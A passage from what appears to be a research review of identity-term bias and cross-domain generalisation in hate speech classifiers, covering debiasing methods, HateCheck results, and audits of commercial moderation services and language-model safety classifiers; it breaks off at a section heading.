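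| Gab | 41.7% | 24.1% | 66.0 | 65.1 |
| Stormfront | 40.2% | 11.6% | 67.7 | 63.1 |

Masking reduced false positives everywhere. But the classifier with masking flagged about one in twenty harmless posts on Twitter that mention a group and almost one in four on Gab, so a developer who tested it only on Twitter would underestimate its false positives on Gab. The Gab rate is more than twice the rate on Twitter without masking.

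The averages over all combinations of platforms follow the same pattern. Masking lowered the false positive rate from 17.4% to 9.1% on the training platform and from 23.6% to 11.8% on the others. Deletion lowered the rate on the others only to 17.2%. Kennedy and colleagues had already found that applying a penalty on group names while training on Gab reduced false positives on newspaper articles.

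The word list came from the training posts of all four platforms, including the "new" one that the classifier had not seen. It might therefore miss a group discussed mainly on a fifth site. The results also conflict with those of Panda and colleagues, who found that masking only the group names during training did not help BERT on template sentences. The two teams used different training data and kinds of test text, and it is unclear which difference matters.

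Masking also did not improve overall detection. Without a fix, BERT's macro F1 fell by 9.6 points when it was tested on another platform. With the identity terms masked, macro F1 started slightly lower and fell by 10.3 points. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that improving fairness somewhat reduces performance on new data. Part of that loss may be missed hate speech about the listed groups, but the published measures do not separate it out.

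Masking the 82 other items was meant to help on new platforms, but average F1 there stayed at 63.9 and false positives barely changed. The way the team chose the words may be partly responsible. They averaged scores across platforms, which favours words linked to hate on every platform over words linked to it on only one, such as "RT", which did not make the final list. Words linked to hate on only one platform are the most likely to mislead a classifier on others.

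### "Black" and "white" on chess channels

Some harmless uses of a group's name do not refer to the group. In June 2020, YouTube briefly blocked the channel of Antonio Radić, who presents chess videos. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that software had misunderstood chess talk of black against white.

In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested whether this kind of mistake was plausible. They ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One, trained on tweets, flagged 1.25% of the comments. The other, a BERT model trained on Stormfront posts, flagged 0.43%. The researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and judged that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and the rest were unclear. One of the harmless comments began "White's attack on Black is brutal".

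The 82.4% is the share of flagged comments that were harmless, not the false positive rate. In a separate check of 100 comments flagged by the Twitter-trained classifier, 87 were harmless, which implies it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of all comments, or roughly 7,400. Hate speech is so rare on chess channels that even a good classifier could be wrong about most of the comments it flags, so the high share is weak evidence that the classifiers misread chess vocabulary.

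Many of the flagged comments contain "black" and "white" near words such as "attack" and "threat", and Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that this combination may have triggered the classifiers. They did not test this explanation by replacing "black" and "white" with "red" and "blue" in those comments, which would have shown how much the colour words mattered.

An identity swap would not fix the mistake. Swapping the colours in "White's attack on Black is brutal" gives "Black's attack on White is brutal", which is just as harmless and has the same violent vocabulary, so a classifier trained to score the two sentences equally could still flag both. Swapping in other groups would produce nonsense such as "Muslim's attack on Gay is brutal". Blindness would replace both colours with IDENTITY, which removes the clue that the sentence is about chess.

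Masking "black" and "white" during training might help, but "attack" and "threat" would still raise the comment's toxicity score. Masking those too would remove useful signs of abuse in other comments. The better remedy is to train on harmless chess comments that contain both the colours and the violent words. As with football, this works only for topics that someone thought to include.

The surrounding words should be enough to reveal the meaning. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh trained word vectors on different sets of comments and used them to complete the analogy "black is to slave as white is to". Vectors from comments on Fox News and CNN videos gave "slavemaster", while those from the chess comments gave "slave", which suggests that chess players use the two colour words in nearly the same way.

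### Mistakes or different definitions?

The chess comments and most of the football tweets are harmless under any usual definition of abuse, so more varied training data could have prevented those errors. Other drops in performance between datasets come from the labels.

Two studies used Founta's tweets but counted different ones as positive. Ramponi and Tonelli counted only hateful tweets, which made up about 5% of their version. Swamy and colleagues also counted tweets that were abusive without being hateful, and got 32%. A classifier that flagged every hateful tweet and nothing else would be perfect by the first definition but would catch only 15% of the abuse by the second. Changing how it treats group names could not close that gap.

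Fortuna and colleagues found that classifiers trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". Yin and Zubiaga attribute this largely to disagreement about what hate speech is. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is also broad, so classifiers trained on it should have an advantage on new data.

When a classifier does badly on a new dataset, it is often hard to tell whether the dataset defines abuse differently or the training data had a gap. When Swamy and colleagues trained BERT to recognise offensive tweets in a collection called OLID, it judged 57% of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets to be inoffensive. Perhaps OLID's raters would have agreed with BERT, since many sexist remarks contain no rude words. But a search for a list of sexist terms found only 55 matching tweets among OLID's 14,100, so BERT may have seen too little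 sexism. More examples would fix a gap in the data, but a different definition would require new labels.

Edman and colleagues had a similar problem when their model had to decide whether a post was aimed at anyone in particular. In one dataset 51% of the training posts had a target, compared with 85% and 88% in two others. The researchers suspect that differing instructions or collection methods caused the gap. On one of the two datasets with mostly targeted posts, the model scored 63.4 with no training and 44.0 after training on the other datasets. But it scored only 52.3 after training on that dataset alone, so conflicting rules between datasets can't fully explain the drop.

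*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues from earlier comparisons that asking a general language model for a verdict does not avoid the problem. In Edman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3 across the 17 tasks, compared with 70.3 for their much smaller trained model. But their prompts left out the datasets' definitions and rating instructions, many of which were unavailable, so some of GPT-5-mini's "errors" may be reasonable judgements under a different definition. A platform can put its own rules in the prompt.

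## Has a debiased classifier learned what abuse is?

In most cases, a debiased classifier probably hasn't learned what abuse is. Debiasing can make it rely less on group names, but it then tends to rely on other suspicious words. Classifiers of this kind have done badly on tests where meaning depends on how words combine.

### What would count as evidence?

A classifier that has learned what abuse is should give the same score when an irrelevant detail changes and a different score when a relevant one does. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls checks of the first behaviour invariance tests and checks of the second sensitivity tests. An invariance test might swap "gay" for "straight" in "My gay neighbour fixed our fence". A sensitivity test might change "Gay people belong here" to "Gay people do not belong here", which should change the verdict.

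Both results should also hold for kinds of sentence that the fix didn't cover. Nobody can test cases that nobody has thought of, so *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) instead keeps some kinds of test case out of training and checks how the model does on them.

Much of the evidence for the fixes comes from invariance tests, which a classifier can pass without having learned what abuse is. A classifier that gives every sentence a toxicity score of 0.14 would pass. So would one that gives 0.95 to any sentence containing a word on a list of insults and 0.05 to all others, as long as the list contains no identity terms.

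| Sentence | Abusive? | Constant score | Insult counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people belong here | no | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gay people do not belong here | yes | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gay people are not idiots | no | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Gay people are idiots | yes | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Replacing "gay" with any other group name changes none of these scores, so both classifiers have a swap gap of zero. Adding or removing "not" reverses the correct verdict every time, but it doesn't change the scores either. Both classifiers therefore have an AUC of 0.5 on these sentences, the same as guessing. The insult counter would do much better on ordinary comments, because so many toxic ones contain insults. So good overall accuracy and a zero swap gap, even together, don't show that a classifier has learned what abuse is.

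### What counterfactual invariance requires

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what it means for a classifier to pass every possible invariance test. Let Z be something that should not affect the verdict, such as the group a comment mentions. Let X(z) be the comment as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

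f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

An identity swap only approximates X(z′), which nobody can observe, and the approximation is sometimes bad. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that developers can check on ordinary data. The right condition depends on whether the text causes the label Y or the label causes the text. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. A film critic's opinion shapes the review, so there the label (the star rating) causes the text. The condition also depends on whether Z and Y are linked by a common cause or by how someone selected the data.

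- If the text causes the label and the link comes from a common cause, an invariant classifier's scores have the same distribution for every group: f(X) ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means "is independent of".
- If the label causes the text, the scores have the same distribution for every group among texts with the same label: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This also applies when the text causes the label and the link comes only from selection, provided that the words affected by the group say nothing extra about the label.

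Developers can then add a training penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions, either overall or separately for each label. The overall penalty can increase errors when toxicity rates differ between groups. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A perfect classifier's score distributions would match within each label but not overall. Forcing it to flag only 8% of the comments mentioning homosexuality would make it miss at least 20 of every 28 toxic ones.

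For toxicity, the correct choice is unclear. Raters label a comment after reading it, which suggests that the text causes the label. But Eisenstein, who also worked on this theory, notes that the direction is often debatable, because the writer may have had the label in mind. In the Wikipedia data, much of the link between group and label came from selection, because collectors had looked for abuse. But hostile people also choose which groups to write about, so hostility may be a common cause of both. If selection and a common cause are both at work, the theory supports neither condition. The theory also assumes that the parts of a text unaffected by the group are statistically independent of the group. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and that the penalty then discards more information than necessary.

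Their experiments with BERT on Amazon reviews show that the choice matters in practice. In one, they marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks were linked to the review's score, then reversed the marks to see how often the prediction changed. The same-label penalty, which was correct for these data, reduced the share of reviews whose prediction changed to 1.4%. The overall penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and its strongest versions made the model much less accurate. In another experiment, the model had to judge from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing. That should not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product, but the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

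### Why invariance is not enough

An invariant classifier does have one proven advantage. Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on new data where only the link between Z and the label has changed. When Veitch and colleagues made such a change by reversing the link between a review's sentiment and its helpfulness votes, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. But the guarantee covers only changes in that link, so making a classifier invariant to group names doesn't ensure anything about how it treats "football" or "attack".

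The definition also doesn't require the classifier to detect anything. When BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, too strong a penalty made it give the same answer to every input, which is perfectly invariant. Satisfying the condition on score distributions doesn't ensure invariance either, because a name could raise the scores of some comments and lower those of others while leaving the distribution unchanged.

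Invariance is the wrong aim for a word like "gay" in "That's so gay", because the word affects the label without deciding it alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that this kind of feature is the more common one in language tasks.

Balanced word counts don't show that a classifier has learned what abuse is, either. Eisenstein showed that a word can predict the label without affecting it, as "gay" did on Wikipedia, and can also affect the label without predicting it. The four sentences in the table above illustrate the second case. "Not", "belong" and "idiots" each appear in one abusive sentence and one harmless one, so none of them predicts the label, yet removing "not" always reverses it. A developer could balance every word in a dataset and still have a classifier that ignores negation.

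### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They chose 29 of 59 candidate abilities to test, leaving out those, such as recognising humour, that they couldn't test with clear-cut examples. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants".

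The HateCheck team wrote most of its sentences by inserting the names of seven groups into templates: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team kept 3,728. The sentences are labeled for hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. "Artists are parasites to our society" is labeled non-hateful because artists are not a protected group, although it would be toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

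The team tested two BERT models, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective (using its score for attacks on identity) and SiftNinja (a moderation tool from Two Hat). The table shows the percentage of cases each system classified correctly on some of the tests.

| Test and example | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
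|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: "[GROUP] lives do not matter" | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Harmless: "No [GROUP] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: "I love [GROUP]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless: swearing, as in cursing a bad day | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

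Perspective scored 96.4% on the first row but also flagged nearly all the harmless sentences in the second, so its high score doesn't show that it understands negation. The average of the two rows is 50% for Perspective and between 36% and 50% for the others, no better than chance. All the classifiers did well on harmless swearing, and Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers could distinguish between uses of a swear word. But the published examples name no group, so a classifier could also get them right by flagging swear words only near a group's name.

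Perspective's results also suggest that equal accuracy across groups is little evidence that a classifier has learned what abuse is. On the templates that differed only in the group named, its accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group, while the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets was right on 35% of the sentences about women and roughly 70% of those about other groups. Yet Perspective still wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

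These results are out of date, since the team tested the commercial services in December 2020 and January 2021. In 2026, Wang and Song reported balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck for four language models, though two of them missed hateful statements about women noticeably more often than the same statements about other groups. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing because, as Röttger and colleagues warn, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

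### A debiased model on HateCheck

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used HateCheck to test ToxDect, the RoBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had trained with corrected labels to reduce dialect bias. They filled 333 templates with each of the seven groups and measured how far each sentence's score was from the median for its template.

ToxDect had the largest identity bias of the models tested. Naming black people raised its score by 33.9 percentage points on average. On more varied test sentences written by a language model, ToxDect caught 96% of the hate against black people and 97% against Muslims, but only 25% against women and 23% against disabled people. It seems to have detected hate largely by mentions of the groups that hate usually targets.

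Jin and colleagues did not test the same network without the fix, so the comparison does not show that the fix caused this bias. ToxDect's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, which makes differences between groups look larger. But correcting labels for dialect did not teach the model a general rule about abuse that it could apply to group names.

### Training on the tests

If classifiers fail HateCheck because they lacked suitable training examples, training them on HateCheck is an obvious remedy. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT this way. They repeatedly held out one group, one of the 29 tests, or a whole class of related tests, such as those on negation, and measured accuracy on the held-out examples.

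Training on the remaining cases improved accuracy on held-out groups and on individual held-out tests. One tweet, labeled hateful, said that men were disgusting. HateCheck does not cover men, but BERT's estimated probability that the tweet was hateful rose from 21% to 98%. Accuracy on held-out classes of tests did not improve. BERT could apply what it had learned about one kind of negation to another kind, but learning about slurs and threats did not help it with negation.

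Training on HateCheck, a set of tests designed to expose shortcuts, lowered BERT's performance on ordinary tweets and taught it a new shortcut. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a trick for avoiding filters, but no harmless ones written that way. After training, BERT's estimated probability that a scholarship request with spaces between its letters was harmless was 1.4%, down from 98.5%.

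### Edits that flip the label

Another approach is to have people make the smallest change to a post that reverses its label, then train the classifier on both versions. These edits are meant to teach it what makes a post abusive, while identity swaps, which keep the label, teach it what to ignore.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared models trained only on original posts with models trained on a mixture of originals and edits. Edits made up about half of the mixture for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. They tested the models on HateCheck and on real tweets containing identity or gender words, taken from other collections. The table gives the results for BERT.

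| Test | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real tweets | Originals | 36% | 44% | 0.60 |
| Hate speech, real tweets | With edits | 43% | 24% | 0.65 |
| Sexism, real tweets | Originals | 16% | 64% | 0.57 |
| Sexism, real tweets | With edits | 37% | 33% | 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 24% | 35% | 0.67 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | With edits | 8% | 13% | 0.88 |
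| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 32% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | With edits | 49% | 41% | 0.53 |

Macro F1 rose every time, so the edits helped on new data. On the real tweets, missed abuse fell by more than false positives rose, which suggests that BERT got better at distinguishing abusive posts from harmless ones. For sexism on HateCheck, the two changes were almost equal, so BERT may simply have been flagging more posts.

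The false positives probably rose because many edits change the identity word. For example, an annotator might make "Women cannot drive" harmless by replacing "women" with "children". A classifier can learn from this pair that the word "women" makes a sentence sexist. Changing "cannot" to "can" would teach it a more useful difference. On HateCheck, models trained only on edits to identity words had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. Combining those edits with other kinds reduced false positives for hate speech without lowering F1.

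The hate speech model's result on HateCheck is the exception, since both kinds of error fell by about two-thirds. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, which may be why the model stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". This is good evidence that the model responds to a relevant change. But Bertie Vidgen helped create both HateCheck and the training data, so the two may be unusually alike. On real tweets, the same model's false positive rate rose.

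### Probing for other cues

A classifier that ignores group names may still depend on some other cue. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested for reliance on negative emotion about a group, a cue that no list of names would cover. "Muslims are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" both express this emotion, but only the first is abusive.

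They ran three RoBERTa classifiers on 140 HateCheck sentences of each kind and calculated

false sufficiency = 1 − average accuracy across all thresholds.

A classifier that gave 1 to every abusive sentence and 0 to every harmless one would score 0. One that rated both kinds the same would be right half the time at any threshold and score 0.5. The classifier trained on TweetEval, a collection of tweets, scored 0.50, so it barely distinguished insults from objections to them. The classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data and on Civil Comments scored 0.40 and 0.41. The Civil Comments classifier is probably Unitary's RoBERTa, whose training was designed to reduce identity bias. If so, that training gave it no advantage here.

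The team also measured the cue inside the networks. They wrote sentences that described groups with words of disgust or anger, and trained a simple classifier to separate the network's internal vectors for these sentences from its vectors for random tweets. This gives a direction v that represents the concept. For any text x, the effect of moving slightly in that direction is

S(x) = ∇h(e(x)) · v,

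where e(x) is the network's vector for the text, h converts that vector into the output for "abusive", and ∇h is the gradient of h. For the TweetEval and Jigsaw classifiers, the move raised the output for all 2,000 ordinary tweets tested. The average effect was about three times as large in the TweetEval classifier as in the other two, which agrees with its worse result on the sentences.

Nejadgholi and colleagues caution that their measures are suitable only for comparing classifiers, and that a good result does not mean a classifier is free of flaws. The method also assumes that a straight line through the network's vectors can represent the concept, and it can test only for cues that someone already suspects.

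Their other results show that some classifiers do use context. On sentences about groups such as doctors and Canadians, the Jigsaw classifier's false sufficiency for sadness was only 0.14, compared with 0.35 for the TweetEval classifier, so the Jigsaw classifier could usually tell "[GROUP] were crushed by the injustice" from "[GROUP] are known for being pathetic".

Jin and colleagues found the same confusion between hate and negative emotion in their 2024 tests, which used GPT-4 to label the emotion in each sentence. ToxDect correctly classified 85% of harmless sentences with positive emotions but only 48% of those with negative ones. For Perspective, the figures were 95% and 83%. People who object to hate speech often sound angry or sad, so this error makes their harmless posts more likely to be flagged.

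Group names should sometimes influence a classifier's verdict. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) examines whether a hateful verdict depends on the group name and whether the name alone is enough to produce one. A hate speech verdict should depend on the name, because an attack has to target a protected group to count as hate speech, but the name should never be enough. For some of the classifiers studied, the word "Muslims" was enough even in neutral text. The classifier whose verdicts depended most on the names also made the fewest errors on abuse aimed at objects, individuals and unprotected groups. A penalty that removed all influence of group names would therefore damage a hate speech classifier, though it would do less harm to a general toxicity classifier.

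### New cues or better use of context?

These results could mean that each fix corrects the model's reliance on only one cue. More hopefully, removing a cue may force the model to learn from the rest of the sentence.

Kennedy and colleagues support the hopeful view. BERT's recall held up under their penalty, and words such as "blamed", "accusing" and "undermine" became more important to it, which they took as a sign that it had learned from the context around identity terms. But a model can use context by reacting to other individual words or by tracking how the words combine. The increased importance of "blamed" is evidence that BERT reacts to other words, not that it can tell a post that blames Muslims from one that objects to blaming them.

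The way training works suggests that a model will often replace a removed cue with another. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks on a group contain openly hostile words and the other 10 resemble "They do not belong here". Without the group's name, a model can still catch 90 by detecting the hostile words, so learning about negation would help with at most 10. If the training data contain almost no sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", treating "die" as a sign of hate adds almost no training error. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, making RoBERTa rely less on swear words led it to flag more harmless tweets with group names, which fits this account.

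Better training data help, but not enough. Calabrese and colleagues found that a Gemma model trained on human-written posts recognised "should be shot" as a threat in one post and missed it in another. When they replaced three-quarters of the training posts with ones that paired every target with every hostile phrase, the model's score for marking targets, threats and similar phrases in unfamiliar posts rose from 23 to 45. Its F1 for judging whether a whole post was abusive rose only from 47 to 50.

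The evidence therefore suggests that the fixes correct these smaller classifiers' handling of individual cues. The clearest signs of learning from context came from training on contrasting examples, as in the mixed edits and the held-out HateCheck tests, rather than from removing a cue. A direct comparison would train the same BERT model with and without a penalty on group names, then test both versions on pairs such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and "No Muslim deserves to live". If removing the cue helps the model learn from context, the penalised version should get more of the pairs right.

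## Do commercial filters and language models still show the bias?

In 2024, five commercial services still flagged harmless sentences because of the group they named. The language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 seldom did so, but two of them showed the bias in another form, missing hatred of women more often than the same hatred of other groups.

### From trained classifiers to written policies

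Platforms have used trained classifiers for moderation since about 2016 (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). These classifiers learn what counts as abuse from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its rules has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier. With a language model, the platform can instead supply the rules along with the post.

Some developers train language models further for this job and call the results safety models. Google's ShieldGemma, which the ShieldGemma Team (2024) describe in *ShieldGemma*, receives a text and a rule, such as a ban on promoting hatred based on race or religion, and must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text breaks the rule. In the team's experiments, the score was

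score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. A platform can then set a threshold, as it would with an older classifier.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a similar model from Meta in *Llama Guard*. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on about 10,500 labelled prompts and chatbot answers, each paired with a list of forbidden categories. To make the model follow the list, they sometimes deleted the categories that a text violated and changed its label to "safe". The same text could therefore have different labels with different lists, so the model could not always predict the label from the text alone.

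Large models are often too slow and expensive to check every post. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms typically save them for difficult cases, such as sarcasm, and use smaller, faster models for the rest. A small classifier with identity-term bias can therefore still determine which posts reach the large model.

Language models have replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations, while one insider says they still remove harmless posts. Neither percentage shows which groups the errors affect. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so they could pick up the reviewers' prejudices.

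Different language models also make different mistakes. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models trained to follow instructions, labelled too little text as abusive. Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on human preferences, labelled too much. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites evidence that language models often disagree markedly about the same text. A fair result for one model is therefore weak evidence that another is fair.

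### What the developers did about group names

OpenAI's moderation service began with the same fault as the early toxicity classifiers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that earlier versions confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful. Their model could also make this mistake with "all immigrants". They suspected the training data, where the phrase appeared in 21 examples, all from HateCheck, and 17 of these were hateful. That is 81%, compared with 58% for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

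They added sentences made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", and labeled them "hateful" if the subject was a group of people and "safe" if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Unlike identity swaps with unchanged labels, these pairs teach the model that neither "black" nor "selfish" is enough to make a sentence hateful, and that it should look for the combination.

Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised a measure of how well the model detected hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Another 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised it to 0.843. Neither increase shows whether the bias fell. Markov and colleagues say that the templates reduced the bias "to some degree" but could not eliminate it, and that "gay" might still raise a text's hate score. A model can also fit the templates with a simple shortcut, flagging any sentence that contains both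 a group and an insult, and it would then flag "Muslims are not selfish" too.

ShieldGemma's developers used counterfactual data augmentation. A language model looked for a group's name in each training example, and a program picked another name at random from the same category. The language model then rewrote the example with the new name and corrected the grammar. People removed bad rewrites, and the rest kept the original example's label.

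This procedure should avoid many of the clumsy swaps that word lists produce. But in Garg and colleagues' experiments, swapped copies reduced the swap gap much less than a direct penalty did, even for the listed names. The ShieldGemma Team acknowledge that labels may still differ when groups are swapped, and attribute this largely to bias in the pretraining data. They publish results for each type of harm but not for each group, so readers cannot tell how well the swaps worked.

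Inan and colleagues describe no identity swaps in Llama Guard's training. Their changes to the policy teach the model which categories to enforce, but they don't teach it to treat all groups alike within a category.

### Five commercial services in 2024

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five services between March and August 2024: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language API. They sent more than five million queries, using texts from four datasets.

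The table compares two of the datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts written by people, and much of its hate is explicit. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements about groups, and its hateful examples mostly avoid slurs.

| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful posts missed, HateXplain | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
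| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

One figure is probably wrong. OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts instead of 33.2%.

All five services flagged a larger share of harmless texts on HateXplain than on ToxiGen and missed a larger share of hateful texts on ToxiGen, as one would expect from systems that rely heavily on explicit vocabulary. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, in contrast to its early treatment of "I am a gay black woman", but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Part of the problem was the threshold, since Perspective's scores separated harmful from harmless ToxiGen statements much better (AUC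 0.83) than its decisions did.

Google's service made some of the worst errors. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. The service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

For the swap test, the team replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant group, for example changing "Latinos" to "white people". This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. They subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's, so a negative result means that naming the marginalised group raised the score.

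Words for most marginalised groups got higher hate scores, though often by a small amount. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ people and appeared in every service. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay", compared with −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Amazon's service also noticeably raised scores for harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. In most of the tests, words for Latinos got slightly lower scores than words for white people.

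These differences were generally larger on harmless text than on hateful text, as Prabhakaran and colleagues had found with celebrities' names.

The researchers then used SHAP to look for the causes of individual errors. SHAP masks words in many combinations to estimate how much each word contributes to a score. Two of the researchers sorted 928 false positives into categories. The table gives the share in which a group's name was the only apparent cause and the share that were descriptive statements.

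| Service | Group's name alone | Descriptive statement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 16% |
| Google | 18% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 12% |
| Perspective | 6% | 16% |

The categories required judgement, and the two researchers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also thought 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were actually hateful. Still, group names remained a substantial cause of error years after Dixon and colleagues published a fix. Perspective, whose developers had worked on the problem longest, had the smallest share of errors due to names alone. Reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech also caused false alarms.

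The services also missed hate speech that did not name its target in a familiar way. Of the missed texts the researchers examined, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% used unfamiliar or indirect names for the target. Adding "Jew" to a list of identity terms may reduce false alarms on that word, but it does not help a classifier catch an insult that uses another name for Jews.

These results describe the services as they were in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues could not inspect how the services worked internally, and most of the companies disclosed little about which model version was running, so later changes are hard to trace.

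### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song ran a stricter test in September 2026. HateCheck's groups do not all appear in the same sentences, so a raw difference between groups may come from the sentences rather than the groups. To avoid this, they used the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups under the same label. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless.

Let e_tg be 1 if a model gets template t wrong when it names group g, and 0 if it gets it right. The group's excess error is

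Δ_g = average over t of [e_tg − average over h ≠ g of e_th],

where h stands for each of the other six groups. Suppose there are four hateful templates. A model misses the version about women in the first two and the version about Muslims in the second, and makes no other mistakes. The differences for women are 1, 1 − 1/6, 0 and 0, so the excess error is about 0.46, or 46 percentage points.

The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had to classify a text as hateful or non-hateful, report its confidence and give a brief reason. In the table, "verdict changed" is the share of hateful templates on which the model gave different verdicts for different groups. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

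| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Verdict changed | Excess misses for women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. DeepSeek was the most accurate model and had the second-largest gap, while MiniMax was the least accurate and had the smallest. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, roughly one in ten. Its excess of 8.3 points implies that it missed only 1% or 2% of the same sentences about the other groups. Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess, at 2.9 points for Hy4.

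Some of the 32 misses are related, because nine were spelling variations and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence about women together with its misspelled copies. But the misses came from 13 of HateCheck's test types, so they were not confined to one odd phrase.

The audit had found nearly the reverse, with texts about women receiving the most accurate moderation of any group. The two results are compatible because the studies used different methods. The audit compared groups by a version of AUC, which ignores where the threshold falls, and its texts differed between groups. Wang and Song tested different systems and counted their yes-or-no verdicts on identical sentences.

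### Group hatred or personal dislike?

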